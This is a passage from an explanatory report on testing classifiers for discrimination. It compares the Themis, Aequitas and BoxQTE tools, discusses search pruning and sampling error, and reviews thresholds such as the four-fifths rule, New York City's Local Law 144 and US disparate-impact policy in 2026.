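| Fair-split tree, protecting gender | 36.55 | 38.40 | 0.52 | 11.27 |
| Fair-split tree, protecting race | 2.28† | 1.78 | 5.84† | 5.80 |
| Altered-data naive Bayes, protecting gender | 2.43 | 2.91 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
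| Altered-data naive Bayes, protecting race | 0.08 | 0.08 | 35.20† | 34.50 |
| Altered-data tree, protecting gender | 0.21 | 0.26 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Altered-data tree, protecting race | 0.12 | 0.13 | 4.64 | 4.94 |
| Standard classifier E | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Standard classifier F | 0.11† | 0.05 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Standard logistic regression | 0.02 | 2.80 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Standard classifier H | <0.01 | 0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

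The fair-split tree that protects gender is a real system that behaves like the loan program. Its group score for gender is only 0.52%, but changing a person's gender changes the prediction for 11.27% of inputs. By the formulas above, about 5.9% of inputs get the favourable prediction only as one gender, and about 5.4% only as the other. The fair-split method is meant to limit a form of group discrimination, and a tree can do that by favouring men in some branches and women in others.

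The same tree has a causal score of 38.40% for race. Its group score is almost as high, so changing race mostly shifts decisions in one direction, and comparing the groups' rates reveals the problem. The naive Bayes classifier that protects race has a similar fault, with scores of about 35% for gender. Galhotra and colleagues conclude that protecting one feature may create discrimination on another. The standard classifiers lend this some support, since none of their census scores is above 2.80%. However, the fair-split tree is the only system they had to rewrite themselves, because the original code was not available. They checked that their version's results were consistent with the original evaluation.

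On the credit data, the gender scores were all below 4%. The highest causal score was 3.98%, for the constrained logistic regression.

The six entries marked with daggers violate the inequality, as does the standard logistic regression on the credit data, which has a group score of 3.94% and a causal score of 2.41%. The inequality is a theorem about the exact scores, so these reversals can only come from sampling error. The largest is 1.7 percentage points. An error of that size would not be surprising with 1,000 draws per group, because the standard error of a rate near one half would then be 1.6 points.

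The logistic regressions also help check the size of the errors, because their two scores should be equal. For race in the census data, the standard regression has a group score of 0.02% and a causal score of 2.80%. The difference is probably an error of nearly three points, because a model that only adds up contributions can't discriminate in a way that the group score misses. The fair-split tree's difference of almost 11 points is much too large to explain in this way, and it is the only clear case in the table of discrimination that the group score misses.

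Themis could avoid such contradictions by calculating both scores from the same sets of copies. The proof would then apply to the sample itself, so the group score could never be higher. But Themis would have to run every copy of each applicant, even after finding a disagreement.

### Searching for individual cases

Later researchers have mostly used the causal test to find as many individual cases of discrimination as possible, rather than to calculate a score. They call each input that counts towards the causal score a discriminatory input. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes Themis, which uses random tests to calculate scores, from Aequitas, which generates tests to uncover discriminatory inputs.

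*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, which begins like Themis, by drawing random inputs and trying every value of the sensitive features. It then searches around each discriminatory input it finds. At each step, it picks one of the other features, raises or lowers its value by one, and tests the result. The most advanced version gradually becomes more likely to pick the features and directions of change that have produced discriminatory inputs before.

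The search works because discriminatory inputs tend to lie close together. Most models rarely change their decision when an input changes slightly. If a model approves a man and denies an otherwise identical woman, it will probably do the same when both are a year older. Themis doesn't use this pattern because it draws each applicant without regard to earlier results.

Udeshi and colleagues compared the methods on six classifiers that predict income from census data, with gender as the sensitive feature. The table gives the percentage of generated inputs that were discriminatory and an estimate of the percentage among all inputs.

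| Classifier | All inputs (estimate) | Random testing | Aequitas, most advanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed for fairness | 3.86 | 3.45 | 70.32 |
| Standard support vector machine | 0.33 | 0.18 | 1.22 |
| Neural network | 0.39 | 0.35 | 2.90 |
| Random forest | 8.84 | 8.34 | 34.98 |
| Decision tree | 0.48 | 0.49 | 6.65 |
| Combination of random forest and decision tree | 7.73 | 8.23 | 37.90 |

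Aequitas was up to 20 times as productive as random testing. For the neural network, it found 10,000 discriminatory inputs in 208 seconds, compared with 6,157 seconds for random testing.

The high percentages in the last column reflect the search much more than the classifier. The support vector machine designed for fairness discriminates less than half as often as the random forest, but a tester who took these percentages for causal scores would think it discriminates twice as often. Random testing ranks the two correctly because every input has the same chance of selection. Udeshi and colleagues themselves used uniform random sampling to estimate the true percentages, and for the first classifier they obtained a 95% confidence interval of 3.76% to 3.95%.

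A large collection of cases still helps developers repair the software. Udeshi and colleagues added some of the discriminatory inputs to the training data and retrained the classifiers, which reduced the share of discriminatory inputs by 43% on average. Akash and colleagues used pairs of inputs to learn simple rules that describe where a program discriminates. For the hiring program, they found 97 rules covering 98% of the cases. When they used such rules to intercept unfair decisions, the number of discriminatory inputs fell from 2,250 to 2.

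Other tools use more information about the model to guide the search. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) criticises Aequitas for learning one set of probabilities for all inputs, although different features matter for different inputs. Its own method follows the gradients of a neural network, which show how each feature affects the output for a particular input.

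*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) goes further and analyzes the model's entire structure. Its tool, BoxQTE, works on classifiers that combine many small decision trees. The trees divide the space of inputs into boxes, and all inputs in a box get the same decision. BoxQTE looks for pairs of boxes with opposite decisions where changing a sensitive feature can move an input from one box to the other. From these pairs it calculates the exact region that contains all the discriminatory inputs, and can then sample any number of them.

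Zhao and colleagues compared BoxQTE with Themis and three directed search tools (AFT, ExpGA and SG) on ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature. BoxQTE produced 503,976 discriminatory inputs in an average of 50 seconds, about 650 times as many as the 771 Themis found in an hour. Also in an hour, AFT found 41,219, ExpGA found 7,989 and SG found 294.

Random testing was therefore not always the weakest method. Themis found more cases than SG on average, and more than ExpGA in both tests on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. In a test on law students' records with age as the sensitive feature, AFT and SG found nothing, while Themis found 75 cases and ExpGA 18,481. A directed search with poor guidance can completely miss regions that random draws would eventually reach.

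The factor of 650 also depends on how many inputs Zhao and colleagues told BoxQTE to draw from the region it had found, which was one million. On a dataset of bank customers, 8.17% of all inputs were discriminatory with respect to age, and BoxQTE returned a million. On the German credit data, only 0.04% were, and it returned 999,987. The counts are practically the same, although the rates differ by a factor of about 200. The credit schema has 20 features and allows so many inputs that even 0.04% of them includes a million cases.

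BoxQTE also gives the exact rate, which it calculates from the size of the region. This makes it better than Themis at both tasks, but only for models whose trees the tester can inspect. The number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the model.

If only 0.04% of a black box's inputs are discriminatory, random testing finds one in every 2,500 applicants on average. A tester who draws 1,000 applicants has a 67% chance of finding none. Udeshi and colleagues say that a model is fair with high probability if Aequitas finds no discriminatory input, but their calculation assumes that 1% of an unfair model's inputs would be discriminatory. At that rate, 1,000 random draws would almost certainly include at least one discriminatory input.

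To show that no discriminatory input exists, a tool has to cover every possible input. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, try to do this for neural networks. They join two copies of a network, give both the same values for every feature except the sensitive ones, and search for an input on which the copies disagree. If the search covers every path through the joined network without finding such an input, and the mathematical description of the network is exact, this proves that none exists. Larger networks usually have too many paths to cover, and Huang and colleagues report an unfinished search as inconclusive. A random test that finds no discrimination supports a weaker conclusion. After testing n applicants, the tester can be 95% confident that the causal score is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 applicants.

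## How does the test search for the features that matter?

So far, the tester has had to choose which features to test. Galhotra and colleagues also designed a search for testers who do not know which features the program may discriminate on. Its task, which they call the discrimination checking problem, is to take a program, its input schema and a discrimination threshold θ, and find every set of features whose group score or causal score is at least θ.

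Scoring every set of features would take a lot of work, because n features form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. The 13 features of the census classifiers make 8,191 sets, and the 20 features of the credit classifiers make 1,048,575. Themis avoids much of this work because adding a feature to a set never lowers its exact score. Once a set reaches the threshold, every larger set that contains it does too, so Themis can skip the larger sets, which Galhotra and colleagues call pruning.

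### Why adding a feature never lowers the score

The loan program approves 65% of purple applicants and 23% of green ones, so its group score for race is 0.42. Adding age bracket splits each race into two subgroups. The approval rates of the two purple subgroups average 65%, so at least one is 65% or higher. Likewise, at least one green subgroup has a rate of 23% or lower. The group score for race and age bracket together is the gap between the highest and lowest of the four rates, so it is at least 0.42. If the purple rates were 80% and 50% and the green ones 30% and 16%, the score would rise to 0.64.

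In general, suppose that adding features splits a subgroup with rate p into parts with rates p₁, p₂, … that make up fractions w₁, w₂, … of it. Then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, and so min(p₁, p₂, …) ≤ p ≤ max(p₁, p₂, …).

Applying this to the subgroups with the highest and lowest rates shows that the highest rate cannot fall and the lowest cannot rise.

The fractions do not have to be equal, so the result also holds for real populations. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves the same property for a measure based on the ratio of two rates, and gives an example of university admissions:

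| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 93.1% | 86.7% | 88.2% |
| Race 2 | 73.0% | 68.8% | 72.0% |
| Both races | 78.0% | 82.6% | |

Gender B has the higher admission rate overall, but gender A has the higher rate within each race. This is Simpson's paradox, which arises here because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2, which has lower admission rates. The group score still rises when race is added to the comparison. It is about 5 percentage points for gender alone, 16 for race alone and 24 for both together.

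The proof for the causal score is shorter. Adding features to the set still allows any change that reversed an applicant's decision before, so every applicant who counted toward the score still does, and the score cannot fall.

### The search step by step

The search works through the sets in order of size, starting with single features and then moving on to pairs, triples and so on. For each set, Themis does the following:

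1. Check whether the set contains any set already on the list of results. If it does, skip it.
2. Otherwise, estimate the set's score by random sampling.
3. If the score is above the threshold, add the set to the list.

The list contains only minimal sets, which fall below the threshold if any feature is removed. The problem is to find every set that reaches the threshold, but the others are just the larger sets that contain a minimal one.

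The demonstration loan program from Angell and colleagues shows how this works. Its schema includes sex, which the program ignores, as well as race and income. The exact scores are:

| Features | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 0 | 0.67 |
| Income | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sex and race | 0 | 0.67 |
| Sex and income | 0.5 | 1 |
| Race and income | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

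With a threshold of 0.2, a search by group score tests the three features individually and lists income. The only pair without income is sex and race, so Themis tests that pair and stops. It scores four sets instead of seven, and the result is "income".

With a threshold of 0.6, no single feature qualifies, so the search lists race and income as a pair. Race therefore appears in the result only when the tester sets the more lenient threshold. At either threshold, a search by causal score would list race and income separately after three tests.

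Galhotra and colleagues also point out that testers who want both scores can skip the causal test for any set whose group score reaches the threshold, because the causal score is never below the group score.

### How much work pruning saves

With 13 features, listing a single feature lets Themis skip 4,095 of the 8,191 sets, and listing a pair lets it skip 2,047. If only the last set reaches the threshold, Themis has to test them all. It therefore tests the fewest sets for programs that discriminate heavily and the most for programs that treat people almost equally.

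Lowering the threshold also reduces the number of tests the search needs, because small sets of features then qualify sooner. On the credit data, Themis needed 3,413 tests to search the fair-split tree at a threshold of 0.7, but only 10 at 0.6. For standard classifier F, the number fell from 920 to 10 when the threshold dropped from 0.6 to 0.5.

Galhotra and colleagues measured how much pruning reduced testing for 16 classifiers, one for each of the eight systems on each dataset. They used a threshold of 75%, a confidence of 99% and a margin of error of 0.05. On average, pruning reduced the number of tests by a factor of 2,849 for group scores and 148 for causal scores. The table shows the range for group scores.

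| Classifier | Data | Tests without pruning | Tests with pruning | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier F | Census | 6,123,000 | 461 | 13,282 |
| Constrained logistic regression | Census | 7,033,150 | 672 | 10,466 |
| Altered-data naive Bayes | Census | 7,730,120 | 75,140 | 103 |
| Constrained logistic regression | Credit | 934,230 | 167,420 | 5.6 |
| Altered-data tree | Census | 7,730,120 | 6,600,462 | 1.2 |

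A few very large values dominate the averages. The geometric means, which are less sensitive to such values, are 151 for group scores and 26.4 for causal scores. In half of the group searches, the factor was 103 or less. Across all 16 group searches, pruning cut the total from about 59 million tests to about 14 million, a factor of only 4.3. Nearly all of the remaining tests come from a few classifiers for which pruning hardly helped.

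These counts are also difficult to reconcile with the published algorithm. The set of all 20 credit features has at least 2²⁰ subgroups, each containing a single applicant. Without pruning, that set alone would take more than a million runs, but the reported total for the whole search is 934,230 tests. Ten tests are too few for a search that begins by testing 20 features one at a time. Galhotra and colleagues may have restricted the search or counted tests in some other way, but they don't explain the discrepancy. The experiment shows that pruning can save a great deal of work, but the reported counts are a poor guide to how much a new user would save.

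### What the 2017 search found

Galhotra and colleagues used the causal score, with a threshold of 75%, to search for sets of features. They then measured the sensitive features in those sets separately and in combination. These are some of the results for the census data:

| Classifier | Features | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-split tree, protecting gender | Gender | 11.2% |
| | Marital status | 36.1% |
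| | Race | 36.6% |
| | Gender and race | 52.5% |
| | Gender, marital status and race | 77.2% |
| Altered-data tree, protecting race | Marital status | 16.2% |
| | Marital status and race | 52.3% |
| Standard classifier F | Race and family relationship | 76.3% |
| | Country and race | 98.1% |

Galhotra and colleagues conclude that software can seem fair with respect to one feature and still discriminate heavily within groups defined by another. For example, a lender might approve black and white applicants equally often overall but treat black Canadians worse than white Canadians. They cite the fair-split tree, which scores 11.2% for gender but 77.2% for gender, marital status and race together.

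This comparison does not show hidden gender bias. The score for the three features includes every applicant whose decision changes with any of them, even if gender is irrelevant for that applicant, so it must be at least the 36.6% for race alone. The three separate scores add up to 83.9%, so the combined score could be 77.2% even if gender never matters in combination with anything else.

A joint score that exceeds the sum of the separate scores is better evidence of a joint effect, because the excess must consist of applicants whose decision changes only when several features change together. For gender and race, the separate scores add up to 47.8% and the joint score is 52.5%, so at least 4.7% of applicants would be in this group. This suggests a joint effect, but the difference is smaller than the 5-point margin of error on each score.

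Classifier F's causal score is 98.1% for country and race together and only 0.05% for race alone, a score so low that it limits what race can add to country. Consider a family of applicants who are identical except in race and country. The census data has about 40 countries, so applicants from any one country make up about one fortieth of the family. If race matters for one of them, it matters for all of them. Race can therefore matter in at most 40 × 0.05% = 2% of families. In the other families, only country can change the decision. Country alone must then score at least 98.1% − 2%, or about 96%, although Galhotra and colleagues list no score for it.

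For the altered-data tree, the same argument leads to a contradiction. Its causal score for race was 0.13%, and the census data has seven marital statuses, so the joint score should be at most 16.2% + 7 × 0.13%, or about 17%, but the reported figure is 52.3%. This may be because the joint scores cover only part of the input space, since the abstract describes the 98% as a share of "an input subdomain". It is hard to draw any conclusion about the software as a whole from the joint scores without knowing which part they cover.

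There is also a more general reason to discount a high score for a large set. If the set includes every feature, each subgroup is a single applicant with an approval rate of 0 or 1. Any program that approves at least one applicant and denies at least one then has group and causal scores of 1. A search over all features will therefore always find some set above the threshold, even for an ideal loan program. The importance of a high score depends on how small the set is and which features are in it. A tester can avoid much of this problem by searching only the sensitive features. The six that Galhotra and colleagues examined (age, country, gender, marital status, race and family relationship) form 63 sets.

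### Dividing a joint score among its features

Once a set is on the list, the tester will want to know how much each feature in it contributes. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, answer a similar question with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one raises the result, and averages those amounts over every possible order.

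We can apply this to the fair-split tree's score of 52.5% for gender and race. If gender comes first, it contributes 11.2 points and race adds 41.3. If race comes first, it contributes 36.6 points and gender adds 15.9. On average, gender contributes 13.55 points and race 38.95, so race accounts for about three quarters of the joint score. Dividing the 77.2% score among gender, marital status and race would also require the scores for gender with marital status and for marital status with race, which Galhotra and colleagues do not give.

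*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) uses Sobol' indices to separate what a feature does on its own from what it does in combination with others, which Shapley values do not do. The indices divide the variance of a program's output into a part for each feature alone and a part for each combination. The basic version requires features to be independent, as they are in Themis's random inputs.

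In the demonstration loan program, the overall approval rate is two thirds, so the variance of the decisions is ⅔ × ⅓ = 2/9. The approval rates for the three income brackets are ½, ½ and 1. Their variance is 1/18, so income alone accounts for a quarter of the total. Race alone accounts for none of it, because all races have the same approval rate. The remaining three quarters come from the combination of race and income. This breakdown shows that race matters, whereas the search with a threshold of 0.2 reported only income.

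### The subgroups that the search skips

Skipping a larger set is safe if the tester only wants to know whether that set's score reaches the threshold. But the skipped set may define a subgroup that the program treats much worse than any the tester has seen. Suppose the search lists race because of the loan program's gap of 0.42. It will then never test race and age together, even if the program approves no green applicants over 40.

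Slice Finder, a tool introduced in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), has a similar rule. It looks for subgroups on which a model performs badly, starting with those defined by one feature. If the model performs badly enough on a subgroup and the result is statistically significant, Slice Finder reports that subgroup and does not divide it further, because larger subgroups with simpler descriptions are easier to interpret.

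Pastor and colleagues object that this can miss important subgroups, because a subgroup's error rate does not determine the error rates of its parts. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the model wrongly predicted that about 62% of non-reoffenders under 25 with more than three prior offences would reoffend, compared with 9% of all non-reoffenders. A search that stopped at this group would not find that the rate for the men in it was 68%. Pastor and colleagues instead calculate the result for every subgroup above a minimum size. They can still skip many subgroups, because if a subgroup is too small, so is every part of it. Their method handles 100,000 subgroups in about 12 seconds.

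A Themis user could check for the same problem by retesting each listed set with one extra feature added at a time. If a set contains one feature out of 13, this takes 12 more tests.

### Sampling errors in the search

Galhotra and colleagues describe the pruning as provably sound, but their proof applies to exact scores, whereas Themis estimates them. If sampling error pushes a single feature's score above the threshold, Themis lists it and skips the 4,095 larger sets that contain it. Some of those may be genuine minimal sets, which the tester will never see. The opposite error is less serious, because a feature that narrowly misses the threshold will probably reappear as part of a larger set.

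Group scores are especially likely to be overestimated. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated a model's results for about 5,000 people, split equally into 5 to 150 groups. On average, the measured difference between the best and worst groups was larger than the true difference, and the excess grew with the number of groups. This happens because chance is likely to have raised the highest estimate and lowered the lowest.

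In the simulation, more groups also meant fewer people in each. Themis draws a separate sample for every subgroup, so its samples do not shrink, but the error still grows with the number of subgroups. Suppose a program approves exactly half of every subgroup, so its true group score is 0. With independent samples, 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05, the average measured score would be about 0.02 for 2 subgroups, 0.07 for 20 and 0.13 for 1,000. This hardly matters at a threshold of 75%, but at 10% the search would report large sets of features for a program with no gap.

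Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of the group rates instead of the range, and subtracting the part due to sampling error. A tester who wants to keep the group score can run each listed set again with fresh, larger samples. The causal score is a single proportion, so it does not have the group score's upward bias.

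## How large must a gap be to count as discrimination?

Themis leaves the discrimination threshold to the user. Galhotra and colleagues define it only as a number between 0 and 1 and recommend no value.

### Thresholds in the Themis papers

Galhotra and colleagues used a 75% threshold for their 2017 search and a 5% threshold to decide which sensitive features to report. Angell and colleagues used 20% in their 2018 demonstration. Neither paper gives a reason for its thresholds.

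The choice of threshold can determine whether software counts as discriminatory. The 2017 paper lists 32 causal scores for race or gender across its 20 classifiers. Five of them reach 5%, two reach 20% and none reaches 75%.

The lowest of these thresholds is also hard to use at the precision of the 2017 search. With a margin of error of 0.05, if the measured score is 5%, the true score could be anywhere from almost 0 to 10%. A margin of 0.01 would be more suitable but would require about 3,150 applicants instead of 127.

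### Differences and ratios

Because the group score is the difference between two rates, it can be small even when the relative gap is large. Suppose a program approves 5% of purple applicants and 2% of green ones. The group score is 0.03, below all three thresholds, but a purple applicant is two and a half times as likely to get a loan as a green one.

The alternative is to divide the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 0.4 here. If h is the highest rate, then

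group score = h × (1 − ratio).

A ratio of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a group score of 0.2 only if h is 100%. If h is 5%, the same ratio corresponds to a group score of 0.01. The table compares a limit of 0.2 on the group score with a limit of 0.8 on the ratio.

| Highest rate | Lowest rate | Group score | Ratio | Group score above 0.2? | Ratio below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 23% | 0.42 | 0.35 | yes | yes |
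| 95% | 78% | 0.17 | 0.82 | no | no |
| 50% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.70 | no | yes |
| 5% | 2% | 0.03 | 0.40 | no | yes |

Every program with a group score above 0.2 also has a ratio below 0.8, but the last two rows show that the reverse is not true.

The ratio, however, depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a program approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.97, but the ratio of denial rates (2% and 5%) is 0.4. The difference is 0.03 either way. For a benefit that few people get, the ratio of approval rates is usually more informative. If nearly everyone gets the benefit and a denial does serious harm, the tester should look at the ratio of denial rates.

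Ratios of low rates also need larger samples than Themis would normally draw. At 99% confidence and a margin of error of 0.05, Themis would stop after about 50 draws for a subgroup with a 2% approval rate. Those draws would contain one approval on average, which is too few to estimate a ratio reliably.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known limit on a ratio comes from US employment law, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of these agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces the law against discrimination at work.

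The rule compares each race, sex or ethnic group with the group that has the highest selection rate. Under the Guidelines, a rate below four-fifths of the highest "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact", while a rate above four-fifths generally will not. The loan program's ratio of 0.35 is far below four-fifths, but the Guidelines cover employment, not lending.

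The Guidelines allow exceptions to this threshold in both directions. A smaller gap can still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not be if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Adverse impact is not automatically illegal, because the employer can defend the selection procedure by showing that it is job-related.

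Software developers often reduce all this to a single number. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024), Raghavan and Kim object that the four-fifths rule does not define discrimination in law. They also call it a crude test that flags some practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do.

The ratio can raise a false alarm when an employer hires only a few people. Suppose 20 men and 15 women apply for three jobs. If the employer hires two men and one woman, the rates are 10% and 6.7%, and the ratio is 0.67. If it hires one man and two women, men have the lower rate and the ratio is 0.38. Hiring three people of the same sex gives a ratio of 0, so no choice satisfies the rule. The exception for small numbers would protect this employer, but a program that checks only the ratio would flag it whomever it hired.

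In large samples, the ratio can miss a real difference. If an employer accepts 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82. The gap is about 13 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the employer had accepted women at the men's rate, 900 more women would have got jobs.

Raghavan and Kim also argue that using such a test as a target while building a model encourages developers to game it. For example, a developer could adjust a model until its ratio on the test data reaches 0.81, without finding out what caused the gap. Raghavan and Kim recommend combining several measures and using the extra information that developers have while building the model.

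### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, applies a similar ratio to software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have the tool independently audited each year and publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of people by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category. If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample.

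The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and the combinations of sex with race and ethnicity. The city uses the categories from federal employment reports, which allow up to 14 combinations. The following example, with four groups of equal size, shows why the combinations matter:

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54% | 36% | 45% |
| Black | 36% | 54% | 45% |
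| Both races | 45% | 45% | |

The impact ratios for sex alone and for race alone are all 1, but when the two are combined, white women and Black men each have a ratio of 0.67. Themis's group score for two features makes the same comparison, using subtraction instead of division.

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and go on using the tool. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which will often remove the smallest combinations. Audits normally use records of real candidates. If there are too few, the rules allow other test data, but the employer must explain where the data came from.

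### US federal policy in 2026

The four-fifths rule is part of the law on disparate impact, which covers neutral requirements that affect groups unequally. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a job that requires lifting 100 pounds. This requirement may exclude more women than men and is legal only if the business needs it. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait.

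The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine of disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into law in 1991, according to SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. In a 2025 executive order, the Trump administration set the goal of eliminating this form of liability "to the maximum degree possible", and the EEOC then stopped investigating cases based on it. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC's only Democratic appointee objected, pointing to the biases that AI hiring tools can contain.

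On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of employment discrimination law, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, responded by removing references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31. NT Lakis expects this change to have little practical effect on private employers (*OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact standard in July, as ABC News (2026) reported, and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August.

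The EEOC also plans to rescind the parts of the Guidelines that interpret the law. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, that would leave other agencies free to keep their own interpretation. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December.

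The statute has not changed. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable for disparate impact, because the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law.

For Themis users, the federal retreat mainly affects findings of apparent discrimination among real people. A racial gap on random inputs shows that the program uses race itself, which is much closer to disparate treatment. Federal law still prohibits disparate treatment in employment.

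### Significance tests instead of fixed cut-offs

A fixed cut-off for a difference or a ratio treats an estimate from 10 people like one from 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the cut-off with a statistical test. The test measures the difference between a subgroup's favourable-outcome rate and the rate for everyone else, and reports a violation only if chance is unlikely to explain it.

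They use one of two tests, depending on the amount of data. Both appear in Ferrara's thesis. The Wald test is for large groups. If the subgroup has n people and a rate of p, and everyone else makes up m people with a rate of q, the 95% interval for the difference is

(p − q) ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m ).

The test reports a violation if this interval does not include zero. Ferrara and colleagues use the test when there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the subgroup.

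If any of those four counts is below 30, they use a Bayesian test:

1. Start with a flat prior, which treats every possible combination of group size and approval rates as equally plausible.
2. Update the prior with the observed counts.
3. Draw many plausible pairs of rates from the result, and calculate the difference for each pair.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these differences. Report a violation if it does not include zero.

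Ferrara and colleagues compared their method with a fixed cut-off of 0.1. They trained one classifier on COMPAS, the reoffending data, and another on Adult, the census data that Galhotra and colleagues also used. They repeated this on 20 random training and test splits of each dataset, and examined subgroups defined by race, age and sex, separately and in combination.

The two methods often agreed, but the published examples include disagreements in both directions. For one small subgroup in COMPAS, every estimate was beyond the cut-off, but the intervals were wide enough to include zero. For another, the gap was beyond the cut-off in about half of the 20 divisions but was never statistically significant. In Adult, one large subgroup had a gap below 0.1 that was still statistically significant.

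These examples show that a cut-off can flag noise as discrimination and miss a small but real gap. Ferrara and colleagues chose a few subgroups to illustrate the point, so we cannot tell from them how often this happens. Consistent results can also be wrong. A test on a very small group will nearly always find no violation, even if the model treats that group badly, because there is too little data to prove one.

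Ferrara and colleagues calculate this limit. The table shows the smallest number of refusals that would count as evidence against a model at the 5% significance level.

| Share of the population that the model refuses | Size of the subgroup | Refusals needed in the subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 6 |
| 40% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 35 | 35 |

In the last row, the test cannot show that the model disadvantages a subgroup of fewer than 35 people, even if the model refuses every member. Refusals are so common that a run of them is unsurprising. If the model refuses 90% of people regardless of group, it will refuse all of a random 35 about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025). A two-sided test at the 5% level allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. With 34 people, the chance of refusing everyone is slightly higher, and the result is no longer significant.

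This limit matters for audits of real decisions, but Themis can always generate a 36th applicant.

### When the number of inputs is unlimited

Themis users can generate more applicants, which also removes much of the reason for using a significance test. With enough applicants, any nonzero gap becomes significant. Ferrara and colleagues argue that their threshold isn't arbitrary, because it follows from the significance level and the amount of data, but a Themis user chooses the amount of data.

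The table shows the number of draws at which a measured gap becomes significant at the 5% level, when both rates are near one half and the samples are independent. The last column assumes each run takes a millisecond.

| Measured gap | Draws per group | Time for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 190 | less than a second |
| 1 percentage point | about 19,200 | 38 seconds |
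| 0.1 percentage points | about 1.9 million | 64 minutes |

A tester can therefore keep drawing inputs to find a violation, or stop after 100 to avoid finding one. The result would depend more on the number of draws than on the software.

Significance is hardly an issue for the causal score. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, one pair of applicants who differ only in race but get different decisions proves that race can affect the decision. A larger sample wouldn't strengthen that proof, but it can show how many applicants are affected.

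One such pair may be enough to require a repair. If the bank has promised that race will play no part in its decisions, any effect of race breaks that promise, so the right threshold is zero. But zero would be unreasonable for income, which a lender has good reasons to consider. It is also a harsh standard for a group gap in a trained model, since the model may have picked up tiny differences that affect almost nobody. For cases in between, someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, since no statistical test can determine that.

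### Testing against a tolerated gap

A tester can combine a judgement of size with a significance test by first choosing the largest gap they would tolerate, and then testing whether the true gap is larger. In the version that Singh and colleagues describe, the test starts from the assumption that

true gap ≤ tolerated gap

and finds the model unfair only if the data give strong evidence against this. Setting the tolerated gap to zero gives an ordinary significance test. With a tolerance of 0.05, a gap of 0.001 would not lead to a finding of unfairness merely because the tester had drawn millions of applicants.

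Suppose a program approves 500 of 1,000 purple applicants and 350 of 1,000 green ones. The measured gap is 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 0.11 to 0.19. If the tester tolerates a gap of up to 0.1, the program fails because the whole interval lies above that limit. If the limit is 0.2, the program passes because the whole interval lies below it. A limit of 0.15 falls inside the interval, so the tester should draw more applicants or report that the result is undecided.

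Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the tolerance by measuring the unfairness of whatever the model will replace. In a hospital, this would be the existing standard of care. A bank could use the gap in its loan officers' past decisions. This makes the limit less arbitrary, but it treats the existing level of unfairness as tolerable, so a bank with a long record of discrimination would get a generous limit. The comparison also works only if the tester measures both gaps on the same kind of applicants, but past decisions come from real customers and Themis uses random inputs.

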